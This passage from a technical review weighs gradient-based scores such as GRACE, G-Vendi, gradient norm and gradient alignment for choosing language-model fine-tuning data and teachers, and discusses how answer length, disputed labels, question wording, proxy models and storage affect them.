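In this simple case, GRACE adds up the mean squared norm within each direction, so a direction with a tenth of the examples counts as much as one with nine tenths. Lengthening the gradients in the rare direction raises the overall mean squared norm by 80% but multiplies GRACE by five. Spreading the examples evenly over the two directions, without changing any lengths, leaves GRACE at 2, so more spread does not by itself improve the score. Panigrahi and colleagues describe GRACE as combining gradient diversity and gradient norm, but it is closer to a measure of norm that uses the spread of directions as weights.

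### Diverse gradients from random answers

The team also tried the student as its own teacher, which showed how G-Vendi can fail. The student's own answers had a higher G-Vendi than any other teacher's, with an entropy of 5.93, or about 376 effective directions out of a possible 512, but training on them gave only 4% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the student answers these questions almost at random, and its answers are wrong in different ways, so the gradients point in many directions.

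A short calculation shows why this kind of spread teaches so little. Let p(y) be the probability that the student gives answer y. Averaged over answers that the student samples itself, the gradient of log p is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each answer pushes the parameters somewhere, but on average the pushes cancel. (The cancellation is only approximate when the temperature is not 1 or when each gradient is an average over tokens.) Gradient norm gives the right warning here, since the student's own answers also had the highest mean squared norm.

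### The information bound for one update

The theoretical case for GRACE is a bound on the generalisation gap, from the same family as the information bounds for SGD. Suppose a trainer leaves out one of n questions at random, and an observer who sees only the resulting parameters tries to guess which one is missing. The less the parameters reveal, the smaller the gap. For a single noisy step, with one answer per question, the argument runs as follows:

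1. Leaving out an example with gradient g shifts the mean gradient by (ḡ − g)/(n − 1).
2. The step adds random noise with variance σ² to each parameter. The observer's information is then at most the average squared shift in the parameters divided by σ².
3. For a plain gradient step, this limit is η²V/(σ²(n − 1)²), where V is the within-group gradient variance.
4. To imitate Adam's rescaling, suppose the step divides the gradient's component along each direction by √λ. The limit then becomes 3(1 + α)η²/(σ²(n − 1)²) times GRACE, plus a small remainder. Here α measures how much the rescaling itself changes when one question is missing.

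The resulting bound on the gap is proportional to √(GRACE/n), so GRACE has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. The proof requires α to be below 1, and α averaged 0.44 across the teachers.

The bound covers one step, while the students trained for four epochs, and its rescaling only resembles Adam's. A more serious problem is that the bound concerns the loss. After training, a student's generalisation gap (its validation loss minus its training loss) had a correlation of only 0.23 with GRACE and 0.17 with the student's accuracy. These losses are hard to compare across teachers, because the team measured each student's losses on its teacher's answers. Even so, the gap probably explains little of GRACE's success, and Panigrahi and colleagues leave open what does.

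### Results for different students and tasks

For each score, the table shows the size of its Spearman correlation with student accuracy. It also shows how many percentage points lower student accuracy is when the score is used to pick the teacher than with the teacher that turned out best. Gradient norm here is the mean squared norm over the sampled answers. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions.

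| Student and task | Gradient norm | G-Vendi | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B, GSM8K | 0.53, 10.8 | 0.44, 14.5 | 0.86, 0.3 |
| OLMo-1B, GSM8K | 0.41, 9.1 | 0.48, 8.2 | 0.74, 0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 0.69, 5.0 | 0.53, 13.4 | 0.89, 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3B, MATH | 0.90, 3.9 | 0.74, 12.4 | 0.88, 3.9 |
| LLaMA-1B, ARC | 0.43, 2.4 | 0.11, 19.1 | 0.56, 1.5 |

(For gradient norm in the top row, another part of the paper gives 0.55 and 4.9.)

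GRACE is by far the best predictor of student accuracy on GSM8K, but the gradient norm alone does equally well on MATH. On ARC, a teacher's own accuracy predicts the student's much better than GRACE does, with a correlation of 0.82. Even so, the ARC teacher with the best GRACE score produced a slightly better student than the most accurate teacher did (59.5% against 58.6%). Qwen2.5-3B had the best GRACE score for all three GSM8K students, so the experiments are good evidence that GRACE can find a teacher that suits small models, but weaker evidence that it can match a teacher to a particular student.

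GRACE's lead over G-Vendi also depends on the accuracy measure. The main results average 16 sampled answers per question, which rewards consistency. When LLaMA-1B gave its single most likely answer on GSM8K, the correlations were 0.70 for GRACE and 0.65 for G-Vendi. When one correct answer out of 16 was enough, the correlations were 0.64 for GRACE and 0.68 for G-Vendi, but choosing the teacher by GRACE lost the least accuracy under both measures.

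The team also tried gradient alignment with the human-written solutions in GSM8K, following LESS, and found that it predicted student accuracy poorly. They suspect that a single set of reference solutions can't fairly compare teachers that reason differently. GRACE needs no reference set, so it avoids this problem. Once a teacher has written its sample answers, computing the gradients takes about ten minutes on one GPU.

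### What a correlation across datasets can establish

A strong rank correlation is a good reason to use a score to choose among candidates like those in the study. However, the 120 combinations of teacher and temperature on GSM8K amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests, because they come from 15 teachers in a handful of model families. Gradient norm mostly separates the families. For example, the Gemma models write very short answers that produce large gradients and weak students, so any other trait that distinguishes Gemma's answers would also appear to predict student accuracy.

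When the teacher stays the same and only the temperature varies, the relationship between norm and accuracy reverses. Raising the temperature increases both gradient norm and G-Vendi, and up to a point it can also improve the student. The correlations with accuracy, signed so that a positive value supports the usual rule, averaged −0.53 across teachers for small norms, 0.59 for high G-Vendi and 0.75 for low GRACE. A small norm therefore tends to indicate a good teacher but a poor temperature for that teacher, so relying on the correlation across all combinations of teacher and temperature would lead to tuning the temperature in the wrong direction.

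As with G-Vendi, the correlation doesn't show that improving the score would improve the student. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a teacher that repeats itself many times before answering. The student can predict the repeated text almost perfectly, so the gradients shrink and the teacher gets an excellent GRACE score no matter how badly the student performs. Testing for a causal effect would require changing the gradients of one teacher's answers and retraining the student, much as the SPOKES experiments did for G-Vendi with web text.

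A high correlation across datasets doesn't guarantee that a measure will pick the best one, which is what a user needs. On MATH, gradient norm and GRACE both had correlations near 0.9, but choosing a teacher by either one gave a student 3.9 points below the best.

### Data rated as high quality

*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), also associates small gradients with good data, but judges the data by automatic quality ratings instead of training results. It examines the structure inside each gradient. The parameters of one layer form a matrix, so the layer's gradient is a matrix too. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular components with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The paper uses two summaries of these sizes:

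nuclear norm = Σ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σ qⱼ log qⱼ), where qⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σₖ

The nuclear norm measures the gradient's overall size, and the effective rank is roughly the number of components that contribute substantially to it. If the singular values σⱼ are 4 and 0, the nuclear norm is 4 and the effective rank is 1. If they are 2 and 2, the nuclear norm is still 4 but the effective rank is 2. The ordinary gradient norm, √(Σ σⱼ²), is 4 in the first case and about 2.8 in the second.

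Effective rank has the same form as the entropy score, but it measures spread within one gradient matrix, while gradient diversity measures how gradients differ across examples. A thousand copies of one example can each have a high effective rank, even though their gradient diversity is as low as possible.

Li and colleagues sorted WizardLM, a dataset of requests and responses, by four ratings. IFD measures how little a request helps a model predict the response, and InsTag counts the topics and intentions in a request. GPT-4o rated difficulty, and a reward model estimated how much people would like the response. For each rating, the team computed gradients of Qwen2.5-7B on the 200 highest-rated and 200 lowest-rated examples. The table gives averages for the "key" matrices, one of four kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers. The other three show the same pattern.

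| Data and rating | Nuclear norm, high-rated | Nuclear norm, low-rated | Effective rank, high-rated | Effective rank, low-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, IFD | 1.3 | 6.1 | 88.5 | 14.2 |
| WizardLM, InsTag | 1.9 | 4.1 | 95.6 | 19.9 |
| WizardLM, difficulty | 1.9 | 3.5 | 91.5 | 18.5 |
| WizardLM, reward | 1.2 | 4.3 | 91.5 | 35.6 |
| Magpie, difficulty | 1.7 | 1.7 | 95.9 | 83.8 |
| Reasoning problems, difficulty | 1.0 | 1.3 | 138.8 | 106.1 |

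On WizardLM, examples rated higher on any of the four ratings tend to have gradients with smaller nuclear norms and higher effective ranks. This includes difficulty, because GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the request, while the gradient depends on how predictable the response is. A clear solution to a hard problem can be easy to predict word by word, so a difficult request can produce a small gradient, even though difficult images have large ones.

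Magpie's creators had already filtered the dataset for quality. On Magpie, the nuclear norm no longer separates the high-rated group from the low-rated one, and the effective rank separates them only slightly. In the last row, the high-rated group is s1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and the low-rated group comes from GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the solutions for both sets.

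These results are weaker evidence about usefulness than the GRACE experiments. Comparing the 200 best-rated with the 200 worst-rated examples makes the difference look larger than it would be among typical examples. Li and colleagues do not train models on the selected groups to compare their accuracy, so their results link gradients to ratings but not to downstream gains.

The ratings may also share a bias toward long, detailed responses. A layer's gradient is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per token, so a very short example cannot have a high effective rank. In a separate test on GSM8K, the nuclear norm for the key matrices was 1.0 with full solutions and 46.6 with bare numerical answers. This difference is much larger than any in the table, although the bare answers are just as correct.

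### How many examples a task needs

Gradient norm does worse at predicting how much data a task needs. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions, using 50 to 5,000 examples. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the model's starting accuracy and 1 was the human level, or the best observed result if that was higher. They measured data efficiency as the area under the curve of rescaled accuracy against dataset size on a logarithmic scale. This area is close to 1 when a few examples are enough. It ranged from 0.17 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to 0.77 for a task about the order of events.

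They then tried to predict each area before fine-tuning, using the gradients of 32 labelled examples per task. They expected tasks with larger gradients to need more data, because the model would have to change more. But the median gradient norm had a correlation of only 0.16 with data efficiency, and −0.11 when they used only examples on which the model had low confidence. The median gradient alignment between pairs of low-confidence examples had a correlation of 0.675. With 30 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The true correlation could be between about −0.2 and 0.5 where they measured 0.16, and between about 0.4 and 0.85 where they measured 0.675. Norm may have some weak relationship with data efficiency, but alignment clearly has a stronger one.

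Alignment predicted the area clearly better than norm only with low-confidence examples. Je and Raffel took these from the lowest tenth of up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, ranked by the model's confidence in its own answers. Alignment's average error was 0.086 with low-confidence examples and 0.124 with random ones, compared with 0.130 for norm. One possible reason is that the model has little left to learn from an example it already answers well, so the direction of that small gradient is mostly noise, and cosine similarity gives it as much weight as any other.

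A straight line fitted to the other tasks converts alignment into a predicted area A, and a simple curve with that area converts A into a number of examples:

A = 0.31 + 0.545 × alignment

examples needed = 5,000^s, where s = f^(A/(1 − A))

Here f is the target share of the possible improvement. For f = 0.8, a task needs about 1,400 examples if its alignment is 0.2 and about 500 if it is 0.5. In practice, using such predictions to reach 80% wasted an average of 748 labels per task and took one extra training run, while labelling 5,000 examples from the start wasted 3,209.

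The correlation was above 0.7 on ten more tasks, but two of these were mixtures of tasks from the original 30. It was weaker for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, though alignment between low-confidence examples remained the best of the four predictors tested. The method failed on broad exams such as MMLU, where accuracy levelled off well below human performance.

### Agreement and coverage

The apparent contradiction between Je and Raffel's result and the G-Vendi experiments comes from a difference in what each study compares. Je and Raffel associate fast learning with high average alignment between examples, which means low gradient diversity, while the G-Vendi experiments associate high accuracy with high diversity.

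Suppose that every example of one task requires the same skill, and all the gradients point in the same direction. In another task, each example requires one of ten unrelated skills, and gradients for different skills are perpendicular. The average cosine between examples is 1 in the first task and about 0.1 in the second. Out of a thousand examples, all of them train the single skill in the first task, but only a hundred train each skill in the second. The task with higher agreement therefore needs less data. Chatterjee expected faster learning on coherent data for the same reason.

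For the same ten-skill task, one training set of a thousand examples might cover all ten skills, and another of the same size only one. The single-skill set has perfect agreement but prepares the model for only a tenth of the test. Average alignment wrongly ranks it above the broad set. The entropy score ranks the two correctly, at 10 for the broad set and 1 for the single-skill set.

In Je and Raffel's study, each task has its own test, so the test changes along with the training data. Agreement among the examples' gradients indicates how much there is to learn. In the G-Vendi study, only the training set changes, so the spread of the gradients can indicate how much of the test the data covers. But the student's own random answers show that spread is useful only if it is along directions that the test requires.

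Alignment also changes as a model learns. In Je and Raffel's experiments, the average alignment between low-confidence examples was 0.21 before fine-tuning, 0.11 after training on 50 examples and 0.10 after 500. Fort and colleagues saw a similar decline in image classifiers once they began to overfit, so low alignment does not always mean a task is varied.

### Gradient norms recorded during training

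Several early signals together can predict the outcome of fine-tuning quite accurately. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B more than 1,300 times with different datasets and training settings, and collected 24 signals for each run. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size and share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run and include the mean and variance of the gradient norm. A model made of decision trees then used these signals to predict the final MMLU score. On 370 held-out runs, its root-mean-square error was 1.47 points, compared with 2.11 for the best competing method.

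Little of this accuracy seems to come from gradient norm. An analysis of the predictor found that the steadiness of the loss during the trial run and the flatness of the loss around the current parameters mattered most, followed by the shares of unusual texts and near-duplicates. The predictor's error was 3.38 points with only the ten trial-run signals and 3.33 with only one of them, the slope of the loss curve. The other nine, including both measures of gradient norm, therefore added nothing measurable to the loss slope, although they might still help in combination with the dataset signals. The training settings also varied between runs, so a norm measured after some training reflects both the learning rate and the data.

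A small gradient norm during training can also accompany very different outcomes. Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, had a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly practise deleting unneeded files from a computer. After each round, they kept the records of its successful attempts and used them to train a new set of adapters on the original model. They compared four training objectives over three series of rounds:

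- Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the usual loss on every token.
- Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token.
- Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) does the same but also penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions.
- The remaining objective adds this penalty to ordinary fine-tuning.

Over the first six rounds, gradient norms stayed low and nearly constant with DFT and ASFT but rose with the other two objectives. After round six, the average success rate was 61.5% with ASFT, 22.2% with DFT and about 3% with each of the others. By round ten, ASFT had reached 92.3%. DFT had lost much of its early success, and one of its three series had stopped because it no longer produced enough successful attempts.

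The objectives explain much of the difference in norm. If the model gives a token probability p, the size of the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − p in ordinary fine-tuning but only p(1 − p) in DFT, before any penalty. For p = 0.1, these are 0.90 and 0.09. DFT therefore produces small gradients on unlikely tokens whatever the quality of the data. Each version of the model also collected its own data, so the comparison does not test gradient norm as a score for one shared dataset.

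Ng and Dodgson tested the data separately by training new adapters on the same records with different objectives. DFT's round-six models had succeeded only 22.2% of the time, but the new adapters trained on their records succeeded 54.2% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 66.8% with ASFT. DFT therefore had low gradient norms while producing a poor model from useful data.

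## Studies of what else changes the scores

Gradient scores depend on the quality of the data and the training objective, but they can also change with the length of an answer, disagreement over a label, the wording of a question or the way a researcher computes the gradient. Any of these last four can change the score without a matching change in how useful the example is.

### Answer length

LESS uses cosines because gradients averaged over tokens shrink as answers get longer. Xia, Malladi and colleagues found that the length of Adam's step falls too, and they sketch a possible explanation. Suppose each token's gradient is a part μ common to the whole answer plus independent noise with mean squared length s². Averaged over N tokens, the gradient has

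mean squared norm = ‖μ‖² + s²/N

because the noise cancels as the answer grows. They doubt that this is exact, since the tokens of one answer are related. It still shows how length affects each kind of score. The table assumes that ‖μ‖ is 1, s² is 64, and the target gradient is μ itself.

| Tokens in the answer | Typical norm | Average dot product with target | Typical cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
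| 4 | 4.1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.89 |

Ranking by gradient norm favours the shortest answers. The average dot product doesn't depend on length, but dot products vary more among short answers, so short answers are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. A method that keeps the top 5% will therefore mostly pick short answers. Cosine similarity favours long answers in this model because their gradients contain less noise.

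Normalising may replace one length bias with another. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) reports that influence scores still correlate with length after normalisation.

The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the decline as a power law in which the norm shrinks as N^(−q). It credits this to *Dynamic data selection with normalized gradient-based influence approximation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) but gives no value for q. In the noise model, q is about 1/2 for short answers, where noise dominates, and close to 0 for very long ones, so a single exponent may not fit both.

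Longer answers seem to have smaller gradient norms throughout training. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 10,000 instruction examples and saving a checkpoint every ten steps. The correlation between gradient norm and answer length was consistently negative.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues also measured how the bias affects selection. They ran LESS once with dot products and once with its usual cosines, and recorded the trained model's score and the average answer length of the selected examples.

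| Target | Random | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11 tokens) | 50.2 (15 tokens) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105 tokens) | 52.3 (20 tokens) | 56.2 (44 tokens) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105 tokens) | 37.4 (19 tokens) | 41.5 (101 tokens) |

Selecting by dot product yielded very short answers for every target and did worse than random selection on two of the three targets. Selecting by cosine similarity also yielded short answers for MMLU, but MMLU questions are multiple-choice, so short answers are probably the relevant ones. Removing all effect of length from a score would therefore discard some useful information.

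The one-step formula is correct here, because a short answer can move the model further in one step when the loss is an average over tokens. But a model trained only on short answers won't learn to write long ones. Xia, Malladi and colleagues suggest that the proper remedy is to select individual tokens, but they thought this would take too much compute for large models.

Cosine doesn't help with scores such as GRACE, which need the gradient norm. An alternative is to multiply each gradient by the logarithm of the answer's length. The logarithm triples between 10 and 1,000 tokens, which offsets the decline in the norm over that range if the norm follows a power law with q of about 0.24. If q is 1/2, the norm shrinks tenfold over the same range, and the correction removes less than half of the decline on a logarithmic scale. Whether the correction works therefore depends on how fast the norm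 falls with length in the data being scored.

### Disputed labels

In classification, the answer is a single label, so its length doesn't affect the scores, but people may disagree about which label is right. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied natural language inference examples that each had labels from 100 people. Steele calls an example clean if the entropy of its labels is below 0.4, which requires at least 87 people to agree, and contested if the entropy is 0.7 or more, as with a split of 60, 30 and 10.

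Using RoBERTa, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters, Steele found a median gradient norm of 52.7 for contested examples and 13.7 for clean ones. The ratio of 3.9 comes from one model and one random seed, but a gap in this direction can arise even when the model has nothing left to learn about either kind of example. Suppose a model has learned the voting shares perfectly, and the recorded label is the majority choice. With votes of 60, 30 and 10, the error vector is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), with length 0.51. With votes of 95, 4 and 1, its length is 0.06. If the model's internal summaries of the two examples are equally long, the contested example has a last-layer gradient about eight times as long.

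A norm also can't tell a disputed label from a hard example or a mistake. Suppose the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the dataset records the first label. The error vector has length 0.93 in each of these cases:

- The label is right, and the model should learn it.
- People would split 30, 60 and 10 over the labels, so the model's prediction is already as good as it can be.
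- The label is wrong, and the model should ignore it.

All three cases have the same prediction and the same recorded label, so telling them apart requires outside information. If 100 people label the example, their vote shares can replace the single label, and the error vector in the disputed case becomes zero. This solves the problem, but labelling costs 100 times as much.

Tracking an example during training doesn't reliably separate the cases either. When Steele trained low-rank (LoRA) adapters, the loss on contested examples rose during training, while full fine-tuning reduced it. The rise was nearly the same with majority labels (0.17) as with vote shares (0.18), so unreliable majority labels don't explain it. A method that looks for shrinking gradients, such as GradFiltering, might therefore treat the same example differently depending on which parameters are trained.

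Gradient alignment did not predict when the model would get worse on contested examples. With adapters, the average gradients of clean and contested examples kept a cosine similarity of about 0.8, yet the model got worse on the contested examples. With full fine-tuning, the cosine similarity fell from 0.95 to about 0.25, and the model improved on both groups. Steele suggests that small adapters lack the capacity to fit both groups. But the comparison covers only the examples with 100 labels, which made up less than 6% of the training data, and leaves out the examples that drove most of the updates. The alignment results also come from a single model and seed.

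### Wording

Selection by alignment depends on the target questions, and therefore on their phrasing. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of each target set, with minor changes to wording or formatting but the same content. They selected the top 5% of the training data with each version and measured the overlap between the resulting subsets.

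They measure overlap as the number of examples in both subsets divided by the number in at least one. Two random 5% subsets would score about 2.6%. The table compares LESS with CIGA, the method Gu's team proposes.

| Target | Llama 2 7B, LESS | Llama 2 7B, CIGA | Qwen3-4B, LESS | Qwen3-4B, CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TydiQA | 41.4 | 42.4 | 62.8 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | 62.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 68.1 |
| BBH | 68.9 | 71.9 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
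| GSM8K | 46.1 | 52.0 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| HellaSwag | 22.6 | 49.3 | 18.5 | 36.6 |
| Average | 48.2 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 48.7 |

Two subsets share about 65% of their examples at 48%, but only 23% at 13%, the lowest figure for LESS. Rewording a few questions can therefore replace three quarters of the selected data.

CIGA reduces this by using the gradient of a single layer. For each layer, it measures the average size of the Adam-adjusted gradient on the target questions and how much the gradient varies between wordings. It picks the layer that best combines large size with small variation, ranks the training examples by cosine at that layer, and blends in a ranking by text-embedding similarity. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of layer, since average overlap without the embeddings was already 56.4% for Llama and 47.0% for Qwen.

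The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network, between layers 12 and 16 of Llama's 32 and between layers 18 and 23 of Qwen's 36. Averaging the scores of several good layers raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

More stable selection improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the five benchmarks, CIGA beat random selection by 2.1 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen, and with Qwen its advantage over LESS was not statistically significant. Many training examples are probably close substitutes, so training on two very different subsets can produce equally good models. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for identifying which examples mattered than for choosing a good training set.

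### Checkpoint and optimiser

Gradients also depend on when in training they are measured. In the *Influence Distillation* experiment, gradient directions could change substantially in the first steps of fine-tuning but then settled quickly. This agrees with Xia, Malladi and colleagues' results for LESS, where a short warm-up was essential but a longer one added little.

Rankings can change even after gradient directions have settled, because a small change can reorder examples with nearly equal scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *ClusterUCB* that influence scores stop being informative after many training steps. They compare LESS, which selects data once, with their earlier dynamic method, which selects a new 5% at the start of each epoch. Over four benchmarks, Llama 2 7B averaged 32.5 with random data, 36.3 with LESS and 38.0 with dynamic selection.

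Some of that last gain may come from showing the model more distinct examples rather than from fresh scores. Over four epochs, dynamic selection can show it up to four times as many as a fixed subset. In the image experiments, drawing a new random subset every epoch worked much better than keeping the same one, but the comparison here doesn't include a baseline that redraws random subsets.

The optimiser affects the scores because Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. For example, if a gradient is (10, 1) and the target gradient is (0, 1), their cosine is 0.10. If the usual sizes are 10 and 1, Adam rescales the gradient to (1, 1), and the cosine rises to 0.71.

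The effect on LESS was smaller than this example might suggest. With a warm-up on the full dataset, LESS averaged 50.5 over three benchmarks using Adam-adjusted gradients and 49.7 using plain ones, compared with 46.0 for random selection. A third version kept only the sign of each gradient entry, which approximates Adam's earliest steps. This gives every gradient nearly the same norm, so it should remove the length bias in dot products, but this version averaged only 47.8. The relative sizes of the entries evidently carry useful information.

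### Proxy models

A smaller proxy model may rank the data differently from the model that will be trained. In the LESS experiments, this depended on how closely the models were related. Llama 2 7B scored between 48.7 and 53.0 on TydiQA when trained on data selected by one of three Pythia models, against 52.7 when trained on random data. However, Llama 2 could select useful data for Mistral. Even within the Pythia family, the 14-million-parameter selector beat random selection by less than one point on average, while the billion-parameter selector beat it by 5.5 points. These results come from a single seed.

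Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, build a proxy, IProX, out of the target model itself. The method has two stages:

1. Replace each weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. The approximation is most accurate where the layer's inputs are large and the loss is most sensitive.
2. Briefly train the compressed model to match the original's gradients, while keeping its predictions close to the original's.

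A test on a small four-layer network shows why the first stage needs this weighting. Ordinary compression barely changed the loss at first, but the Spearman correlation between the compressed and original influence scores fell much faster. A proxy can therefore predict nearly as well as the target model but rank the training data quite differently.

For the language models, the team used each proxy to select 5% of Dolly, an instruction dataset, and fine-tuned the target model on that subset. The table gives the average over MMLU, BBH and TydiQA. The IProX columns show the largest and smallest versions, which remove 30% and 70% of the parameters in the compressed layers.

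| Target model | Scored by itself | Smaller model from the same family | IProX, largest | IProX, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.2 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.7 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.2 | 59.1 | 61.6 | 60.4 |

Scoring with an ordinary small model as a proxy lowers results by 0.9 to 2.2 points compared with scoring with the target model itself, and IProX recovers some or all of this loss. The smallest IProX models are larger than the ordinary proxies in three of the four model families, so part of their advantage may come from size. For Llama, scoring took about 90 minutes with the target model, 40 with the ordinary proxy, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the IProX model.

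The largest IProX beat the target model's own scores in three of the four cases. Unless this was chance, the target's ranking is not the best possible ranking of useful data. The table doesn't include random selection, so it is hard to judge how useful any of these rankings is.

Few studies test agreement directly at this scale. Chen, Qi and colleagues report rank correlations for the small network, but for the Llama model they measure how closely the selected data resembles the target task. *Select or Project?* (2026) discusses two other tests. One compares scores with an approximation of the effect of retraining, which may or may not measure real influence. The other requires extra training to teach a model new facts, then checks whether the scores trace those facts to the right examples.

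A compromise that takes less compute is to check the proxy on a small sample. Schmidt and colleagues describe STAFF, which sorts examples into bands by their gradient norm on a small model, then computes the norm on the target model for a few examples from each band. If the target model's norms are unexpectedly large in one band, STAFF takes more examples from it. This corrects differences between bands, but the order within each band still comes from the small model.

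### Storage and computation

Full gradients are too large to store. Each entry takes two bytes at the usual precision, so one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. Je and Raffel calculated that storing full gradients for only 32 examples per task would take about 512 gigabytes, so they used adapter gradients instead. LESS also uses adapter gradients and compresses them by random projection. The table shows the storage needed at one checkpoint for the 270,000 examples in the LESS experiments, at two bytes per number.

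| What is stored | One example | 270,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | 4,320 TB |
| Gradient of LESS's adapters for Llama 2 7B (135 million parameters) | 270 MB | 73 TB |
| The same adapter gradient, projected to 8,192 numbers | 16 KB | 4.4 GB |

Random projection affects compute and storage more than it affects the scores. It shifts a cosine by roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of directions projected onto, or about 0.01 for 8,192 directions and 0.03 for 1,024. Examples with nearly equal scores may change order, but larger differences remain. In single runs of LESS, reducing d from 8,192 to 1,024 lowered the benchmark average from 49.7 to 48.4, still above the 46.0 for randomly selected data.

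Adapters are more likely to change the scores, because their gradients contain only the part of the full gradient that the adapters can act on, and this part may not be typical of the rest. Je and Raffel found that it was enough to predict data efficiency. But Steele found cosines of 0.8 with adapters and 0.25 with full fine-tuning, which shows that the choice of trainable parameters can greatly change how gradients relate during training. It is safest to score data with the same kind of training that will follow.

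Projection reduces storage but not computation, because the program still has to compute each gradient before compressing it. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) counts a gradient as three forward passes, so scoring at four checkpoints takes twelve passes per example, compared with one for perplexity. The faster dot products in GREATS reduce this computation without changing the ranking.

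ClusterUCB saves computation by scoring fewer examples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compute every example's gradient once, after 20 training steps, and group the examples into 150 clusters by the cosine similarity of their gradients. They then score a few examples from each cluster and draw most of the rest from clusters that have produced high scores. This can miss useful examples in low-scoring clusters, but when LESS scored 20% of the examples this way, it averaged 36.8 on the four benchmarks, compared with 36.3 when it scored all of them and 34.6 when it scored a random 20%. The method needs about 1.8 gradients per example, including the one for clustering, instead of four.
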